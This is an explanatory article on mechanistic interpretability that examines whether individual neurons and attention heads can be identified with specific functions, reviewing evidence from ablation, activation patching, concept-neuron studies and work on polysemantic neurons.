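# Revised claims that neurons and attention heads are particular functions

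## What is claimed when a part of a network is said to be a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the network's internal procedure by hand, researchers then have to work out what the weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering, in which the researcher divides the network into parts, proposes a function for each, and tests the proposal.

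One well-known early proposal was that single neurons in a network detect single concepts, such as dogs. Another was that the induction head, a component of language models, is the mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers later narrowed both proposals. In its strongest form, each is the claim that a part identified by its structure (this neuron, this head) is the same thing as a part identified by its function (the dog detector, the mechanism of in-context learning). Researchers often use the same words to make weaker claims.

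### Neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input, such as a picture or a passage of text, in successive layers, and a neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 1,000 neurons yields a list of 1,000 activations, which mathematicians treat as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

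A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the activations. If three neurons have activations 2, 5 and 1, the direction with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give the middle neuron's activation, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction, with only one non-zero weight.

There are endlessly many directions and only 1,000 neurons, so expecting the neurons to be the meaningful directions requires a reason. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual one. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the output, so no set of axes would be special. The non-linear function breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes single neurons more likely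 to have a meaning of their own, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Transformers, attention heads and loss

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. The stream itself has no non-linear function, so the rotation argument applies fully, and there is no special reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

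The neurons of a transformer are in its feedforward layers. If x is the content of the stream, a neuron's activation is g(x · w_in), where g is the non-linear function and w_in is the vector of incoming weights. The neuron multiplies this activation by its vector of outgoing weights, w_out, and adds the result to the stream. The incoming weights determine when the neuron is active and the outgoing weights determine what it contributes, and the two need not match.

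An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head also computes a value from each position, takes the weighted sum of the values, and passes it through an output matrix into the current position's stream. The output at position i is the sum over all j ≤ i of a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O, where a_ij is the weight on position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where the head reads, are separable from the values and outputs, which determine what it copies.

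*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which an attention head and a neuron work together to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron, in the next layer, responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

At the end, the model converts the stream at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text, and a part of the model helps prediction if the loss would be higher without it.

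### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest way to guess a part's function is to run many inputs through the network and look for what the inputs that activate the part most have in common. This method yields only a correlation, and the person looking at the inputs supplies the concept. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators found very different meanings in the same directions, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They add that the method tends to produce plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions.

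Ablation instead intervenes on the part, overwriting its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on an unrelated input, to see what gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Ablation is imprecise. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Removing an activation damages whatever depended on any of these. Ablation can also understate a part's role, because in some models other heads compensate when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

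Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about which landmark was named. The language and form of the sentence were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the shift. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-specialists, concludes only that the activation was sufficient to produce the new behaviour in that context.

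Activations can be swapped in either direction, and the results can differ. Putting an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. In the Nobel example, suppose the input to the failed run is random words. Restoring the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace" at its own position. Yet replacing either one in the successful run with its counterpart from the failed run destroys the answer, so a researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would miss the head.

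### Four readings of "this is a dog neuron"

Calling a neuron in an image classifier a "dog neuron" may mean only that the neuron responds to dogs, in that its activation tends to be higher when a dog is in the picture. It may mean that the neuron detects dogs and nothing else. It may also mean that the network uses the neuron as its dog signal, so that the activation helps produce the answer "dog". Or it may be the identity claim that the neuron is the network's dog detector.

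The following invented numbers give one neuron's activation for six pictures, and the probability of the answer "dog" before and after a researcher sets that activation to zero.

| Picture | Activation | "Dog", intact network | "Dog", neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 9 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Terrier | 7 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Poodle | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wolf | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
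| Teacup | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The activations alone show that the neuron responds to dogs, since they average 5.3 for the three dogs and 2.3 for the rest. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people conflate when they say that an internal state represents something: the state carries information about it, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. For instance, signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them further before that information is easy to read out. Responding to dogs amounts only to carrying information about them, and a great many neurons may do that.

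The claim that the neuron detects dogs and nothing else is also about activations, but the strongest activations are not enough to test it. Someone who looked only at the top two pictures would see two dogs and miss the poodle and the wolf, which refute the claim. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure how well such a claim holds by treating the label as a prediction of when the neuron's activation will be above zero. Precision is the share of inputs under the label on which the neuron is active, here two dogs out of three, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the neuron's active cases that the label covers, here two out of four, or 0.5. If only activations above 5 counted, the cat would drop out and recall would rise to 0.67, so such a claim needs a stated threshold as well as a stated set of inputs.

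Finding out whether the network uses the neuron as its dog signal requires changing the neuron's activation. Setting the activation to zero lowers the probability of "dog" for the labrador from 0.95 to 0.60. Suppose also that giving the neuron its labrador value of 9 while the network processes the teacup raises "dog" from 0.01 to 0.35. Both results support the claim, provided that the swap does not raise "wolf" and "cat" just as much. A neuron can therefore serve as a dog signal without being an accurate dog detector. Conversely, a neuron that is active for every dog and nothing else is an accurate detector, but it contributes nothing if its outgoing weights are all zero.

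*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) formally distinguishes two functions. The first maps the input to the neuron's activation, and the second maps the activation to the network's output, with the rest of the network held fixed. A description of one may not fit the other, and the paper recommends that an ideal explanation cover both.

Huang and colleagues examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. For 300 neurons with highly rated labels, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. They then swapped activations in tasks that depended on the labelled concept. If a neuron carried the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it takes for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and no single neuron changed the answer in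 the predicted way. These results are stronger evidence against that set of labels than against neurons in general. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had far more effect, but hundreds of them had to be swapped to get it.

The wolf raises a different difficulty. It activates the neuron at 6, which pushes the network towards a wrong answer, so one could call the neuron a dog signal that misfires on wolves or an accurate signal for dog-shaped animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this to an old question about what makes an internal state stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. It distinguishes the vehicle, the part that does the representing, from the content, what that part represents, and notes that researchers use the word "feature" for both. Baker and colleagues show why researchers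 cannot settle this from activations. If representing is only carrying information, the neuron represents "dog or wolf" and is never wrong. Its response to the wolf counts as an error only once somebody has specified the task as telling dogs from other animals.

The strongest claim is that the neuron is the network's dog detector, because "the" implies that no other part detects dogs. The poodle example rules this out. The network answers "dog" with a probability of 0.88 while the neuron's activation is zero, so something else in the network must be detecting the dog. The labrador example also suggests this, since "dog" keeps a probability of 0.60 after the ablation. The neuron may still be one component of a larger detector, or one of several detectors.

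### The indiscernibility of identicals

The reasoning about the poodle relies on the principle that if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. This is called the indiscernibility of identicals, or Leibniz's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* writes it as x = y → ∀F(Fx ↔ Fy), where F stands for any property. Simons (1998), in *Identity of indiscernibles*, notes that philosophers widely accept it as a logical truth but often doubt the converse, that things alike in every respect are identical.

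The principle suggests testing any identity claim about a network by looking for something true of the part and false of whatever performs the function. The neuron is inactive when the picture shows a poodle, but whatever detects dogs in that network is active, so the neuron is not the dog detector. One such difference is enough, as long as it is in the things themselves and not just in what somebody knows about them.

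## Neurons said to stand for single concepts

A concept neuron is a neuron that researchers take to stand for one human concept, such as faces, beds or praise. The idea came to artificial networks from neuroscience, where people had debated it for decades. Someone who says that a neuron stands for faces, or calls one a "dog neuron", may mean only that it responds to faces or dogs, or may mean something stronger.

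### Grandmother cells and distributed patterns

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. Under this doctrine, what a person perceives at a given moment depends on activity in relatively few of the brain's high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a single neuron that is active only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother.

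The rival view is that brains and networks use distributed representations. Geoffrey Hinton, who developed this view for artificial networks in the 1980s, proposed that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. With distributed representations, however, nobody can tell which concept is present by looking at a single unit.

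A cell that responds to grandmothers could exist under either view, so finding one doesn't show which view is correct. The views differ over what else activates the cell and how many other cells also respond to grandmothers.

The best-known recordings, by Quiroga and colleagues (2005), came from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one cell responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. A photograph and a written name look nothing alike, so the cell seemed to respond to the person rather than to visual features. Even so, Quiroga and colleagues argued in 2008 that these were not grandmother cells. If only one cell in the region responded to Berry, an electrode would almost never have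 found it, so there were probably many. And since each patient saw only about a hundred pictures, the cell may well have responded to other things the patient wasn't shown.

Neuroscientists gradually shifted from studying single cells to studying the information that many cells carry together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which details of the task could still be decoded from the population after the individually selective cells were excluded. They argue that interpretability research has since followed much the same path.

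### Cats, faces and sentiment

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) named the grandmother cell as the inspiration for *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They wanted to know whether a network could form a face detector without labels showing which pictures contained faces. They trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines.

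They then tested every neuron on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted any activation above the threshold as the answer "face", and kept the best result. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they removed the frames with faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so most of its advantage came from training on faces.

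The "cat neuron" became the famous one, although it was the weaker detector. On a test with the same proportion of positives, it classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, against about 67% for the best simple filter. This supports the claim that the neuron responds to cats, but hardly the claim that it detects only cats, since it was wrong about a quarter of the pictures. Le and colleagues also didn't change the neuron's activation to see what depended on it, so their experiments don't show whether the network used it as a cat signal.

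Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had stronger evidence in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network with a layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the activations to sort reviews into positive and negative, and noticed that one unit contributed a lot. On film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

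The researchers also held the unit at fixed values while the model generated text. At the positive extreme, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it mostly produced complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. This is evidence that the unit's outgoing weights affect the sentiment of the text, which the cat experiments couldn't show.

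Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment, but the gap shows only that the other units add little once the sentiment unit is included, which would also be true if they duplicated its information. Donnelly and Roegiest found in 2019 that removing the unit from the classifier's inputs barely reduced accuracy, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit alone. The unit is therefore not the only place where the network represents sentiment. Their finding doesn't contradict the steering result, because they removed the unit from a classifier's inputs, not from the model while it generated text.

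### Random directions and rotated layers

A neuron that responds reliably to one concept may not be special if any other direction in the layer would respond just as meaningfully. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this on networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs, by comparing the pictures that gave the highest values for single units with those for random directions. The top digits for one unit all had a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked just as meaningful to the eye, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

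In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of visual inspection to measure how well a unit matches a concept. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Each filter counts as one unit, so a unit's output is a map of activations instead of a single number. They assembled pictures in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours to objects. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions, then compared the region above the threshold with the region marked for each concept. The score is the total area the two regions share across all the pictures, divided by the total area that either covers.

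A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. Two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only eight pixels, since eight of the 192 pixels they cover together is about 0.042. The labels still agreed fairly well with human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the units they considered interpretable, and accepted labels written by people for 91%.

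In their main experiment, they applied a random rotation Q to the activations f(x) of a layer with 256 units. If g is the rest of the network, applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ before g leaves the output unchanged, since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so only the axes change. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less.

Both results can be true because they come from different measurements. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few top-ranked pictures for each direction and accepted any property those pictures shared. Bau and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and counted every place where a unit was strongly active. For example, one unit might be active exactly where there are lamps and another exactly where there are beds, with 100 pixels of each in the collection. The top pictures for an equal mixture of the two may all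 be bedrooms with a bedside lamp, which looks like a concept. But if the mixture's 100 most active pixels are half lamp and half bed, its score for "lamp" is 50/150, or 0.33, compared with 1 for the lamp unit. A random rotation mixes all 256 units, so the scores fall much further.

The rotation experiment therefore supported treating that layer's neurons as special, but it didn't show that every neuron detects a single concept or that a neuron's meaning can be read from the examples that activate it most.

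Later work on language gave more reason to doubt that a neuron's top examples show what it stands for. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single units in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

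Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for single units and 82% of the top sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections of text, a unit had on average 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different cluster lies furthest along that direction in each. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others. The paper did find a little real structure. For about 27% of pairs of a unit and a word, the word's frequency in the novels rose or fell steadily with the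 unit's activation, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

The BERT result is weaker evidence against single-concept neurons than it first appears, because what the study calls neurons are coordinates of the model's final-layer output, taken at a marker token at the start of each sentence. These coordinates belong to the residual stream. There was no special reason to expect its axes to be meaningful, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well. The warning about method still applies to any neuron, because a label based on one collection of texts may describe that collection rather than the neuron.

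### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron can respond to one class of picture much more than to others and still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how far this happens. They took the class with the highest average activation and compared it with the average over all other classes:

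selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

The index is 0 for a unit equally active for every class and 1 for a unit active for only one. The invented dog neuron, with averages of 5.3 for dogs and 2.3 for everything else, would score 0.39.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss rose. If selective units mattered most, removing more selective units should have raised the loss more. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, removing selective units again did no more harm than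 removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may mislead people about how networks work. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for the classes in the task, not for other features such as wheels or curves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding but objected to averaging the damage over all classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy could hardly show it. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

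With 365 classes and 200 test pictures in each, some class will do badly by chance whatever a researcher removes. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation on a randomly rotated copy of the layer. Removing a rotated direction did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing an actual unit did. *Network Dissection* had already found that the neuron axes matter for the labels units receive, and this result shows that they also matter causally. A unit's selectivity predicted the size of the worst damage quite well but was less good at predicting which class would be hit worst. A classifier given a unit's selectivity scores named that class correctly 38% of the time, which is far above chance among 365 classes.

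Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can't show whether networks need selective units in the first place. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks didn't need selectivity to perform well, and in some cases it made them worse. This counts against the idea that networks have to work through concept neurons, but a network that has a unit selective for beds may still use it.

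Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) gave the strongest defence of interpretable units in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They removed four of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognised places, choosing those whose individual removal most harmed its recognition of ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.5%, while removing the other 492 left it at 77.7%.

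In that experiment Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect and read the labels afterwards, so a sensible label could only confirm their choice. They reversed the order in a network that generates pictures of churches, first picking the 20 units whose activity best matched the regions showing trees, then setting those units to zero. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. Switching on 20 door units added doors that suited each building in size and style, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree.

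Bau and colleagues labeled the units before intervening on them, and the effects matched the labels, which is good evidence that the network uses those units as the labels suggest. Huang and colleagues later found that in GPT-2 XL, neurons chosen by their labels had little more effect than randomly chosen ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the results conflict, but Bau and colleagues manipulated 20 units at a time and took their labels from measured overlap rather than from descriptions written by a language model.

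The evidence concerns groups of units, and nearly half the tree area remained. A unit in a picture generator also cannot be a detector in the ordinary sense, because it is active before the picture exists. In a similar network that generates kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a large window would appear, but windows also appeared when that unit was inactive, so the unit helps draw windows but is not the network's only means of drawing them.

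### Curves and Spider-Man

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to show that neurons detect one thing and nothing else. It studies ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and argues that each detects curves of a particular orientation. The paper separates several claims that the word "detects" can cover. One is that the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies them. Another is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. A third, which the paper calls purity, is that the neuron has no meaningful second function.

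One of Cammarata and colleagues sorted over 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures and curves facing another way. For the neuron they examined most closely, strong activations nearly always meant a curve, but these were rare, and weak activations were much more mixed. When each activation is weighted by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller had missed. They found such curves by tracing which earlier neurons had caused the activation, so they were using the network to help correct the labels they judged it by.

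Drawn curves are better evidence, because whoever draws a curve knows exactly what is in the picture. Simple curves raised the neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and the activation fell as the curve turned away from the preferred orientation. Barely visible changes to the drawing also changed the activation sharply, so the detector is accurate but fragile. *Curve Circuits* (2021), from the same project, uses the network's weights to explain how the network computes these activations. It also describes artificial neurons, built by hand, that behaved much like the originals.

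This evidence is mostly about what activates the neurons, and much less about what the network does with their output. It also doesn't show that the ten neurons do all the curve detection in their layer. Together they left gaps at some orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports evidence that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret also contribute to curve detection.

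The closest artificial counterpart to the Halle Berry cell is a neuron in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The neuron is near the end of the network and responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". They compared it with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. They found no exact equivalent of the Jennifer Aniston cell, another of Quiroga's examples, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* does respond to her.

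This is strong evidence that the neurons respond to something more abstract than appearance. The evidence about how CLIP uses them is less direct. Goh and colleagues showed that misleading words written in a picture could make CLIP misclassify it. This is what one would expect if the same neurons respond to a thing and to its name, but it doesn't establish what any particular neuron contributes.

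The "Spider-Man neuron" also responds to photographs of ordinary spiders, so its name is too narrow. A broader label, such as "spider-themed", would fit. For many other neurons, no broader label works because the things that activate them have nothing obvious in common. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, these polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle to explaining InceptionV1 neuron by neuron.

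## Polysemantic parts, with several unrelated functions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron has no single function, and it makes the rest of the network harder to explain. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which researchers can't examine separately. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

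### Testing for a shared property

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may be detecting something they share that people overlook, such as "sleekness". AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, explains that a sleekness detector should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers can test this by showing the network pictures of snakes and ferrets and recording the neuron's activation. They can also use feature visualization, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise the neuron's activation. If the neuron detects sleekness, some of the resulting pictures should contain snakes or ferrets.

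According to AISafety.info, researchers who ran such experiments on neurons like this one found only cats and cars. Olah and colleagues report the same for the InceptionV1 neuron. Feature visualization produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property they all shared.

These results count against sleekness, but somebody could propose another shared property, which would need its own test. Some property will always fit, even if it is only a list such as "being part of a cat or the front of a car". Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore means that no description simpler than such a list predicts when it is active. The neuron's incoming weights provide a partly independent check. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors to suggest a second cause of activation, although they couldn't explain many of the smaller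 weights.

### One function under the wrong label

A neuron's label can also be wrong even when the neuron has only one function. Chris Olah has given the example of a supposed golden retriever detector that turns out to respond to U-shaped floppy ears, and so to several breeds. The example below uses invented activations to compare this neuron with one that has two functions.

| Picture | Floppy-ear neuron | Retriever-and-car neuron |
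|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 8 | 8 |
| Golden retriever, ears hidden | 0 | 8 |
| Spaniel | 8 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 0 | 7 |

The label "golden retriever" is inadequate for both neurons. A better label for the floppy-ear neuron accounts for all four activations. The old label was correct but incomplete for the other neuron, and it can be fixed only by adding "or the front of a car".

Sometimes a neuron has a broader function than its label suggests, as with the "Spider-Man neuron" that also responds to ordinary spiders. An automated system can mistake one broad function for several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to list the separate meanings of neurons in other language models. An earlier method had described one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as "names of specific U.S. cities", with examples such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope instead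 listed three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each meaning includes the one before it, so they are not three separate functions.

A language-model neuron that seems polysemantic may have a single function, which is to recognise a word whatever it means. For example, a neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank" in both texts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 ambiguous words to compare neuron activations for sentence pairs that had the same word in different senses with those for pairs that had different words in the same sense. In all nine models they tested, activations were more alike when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared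 word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated these neurons shared a word. This is a proportion of input pairs, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are mislabelled. When they corrected the score in GPT-2, it stopped flagging an average of 10.4% of these neurons per layer. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. On this evidence, word recognition explains some apparent polysemanticity but leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

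A single concept is hardest to recognise when nobody has a word for it. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1, which they named high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of a small area has fine detail and the other side is smooth. The pattern is easy to understand once someone has described it, and the neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects, particularly against a blurred background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, allows for "machine-specific" concepts, which are coherent, reusable units in the network with no natural human description.

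Arithmetic provides an example in which the hidden concept is exact. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Some neurons in such a network would respond to the sum x + y. A researcher who varied one number at a time would find that either a large x or a large y activates such a neuron, and might wrongly conclude that it has two meanings. Researchers can discover the mistake because "x + y is large" predicts the activations better than "x is large or y is large", but only if they think of the better description.

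### How common polysemantic neurons are

As of 2023, the largest attempt to label neurons automatically was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8, and only 5,203 (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations.

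The other 98% of neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI notes that a neuron might represent many concepts, or one concept that humans don't understand or have words for. GPT-4 may also have written a bad explanation. Its explanations were worse than those written by people, and their scores improved when it revised them after looking for counterexamples.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning either. Huang and colleagues point out that the score is based on only ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of what it covers. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the score will almost never reveal the mistake.

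This is how labels with scores of at least 0.8 could do so poorly when Huang and colleagues measured their precision and recall. Among these labels, scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.1). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The label predicted the neuron's strongest activations well, but the neuron did not reliably detect days of the week.

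Liu and colleagues counted meanings directly and found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in the Llama-3.1-8B layers they examined, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. They analysed only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical. The count also depends on how finely GPT-4o divides a description and how the software then groups the pieces, and the method can count one concept several times, as it did with the neuron for town names. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) avoids some of this problem by scoring how much a unit's descriptions differ. One unit in GPT-2 XL has the descriptions "quantities", "personal experiences or opinions" and "indefinite articles", which are hard to see as broader and narrower versions of one concept.

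Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that polysemanticity is pervasive, but their definition makes it easy to find. They rank a layer's units by how active they are for each class of text, and call a unit polysemantic if it is in the top 30% for more than one class. In GPT-2, over 60% of the top units for positive film reviews were also top units for negative ones. A unit that responded to film reviews of any kind would count as polysemantic, although it has one obvious meaning. With four classes, the top groups add up to 120% of the units, so some units must count as polysemantic however they respond. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, as in the study of BERT.

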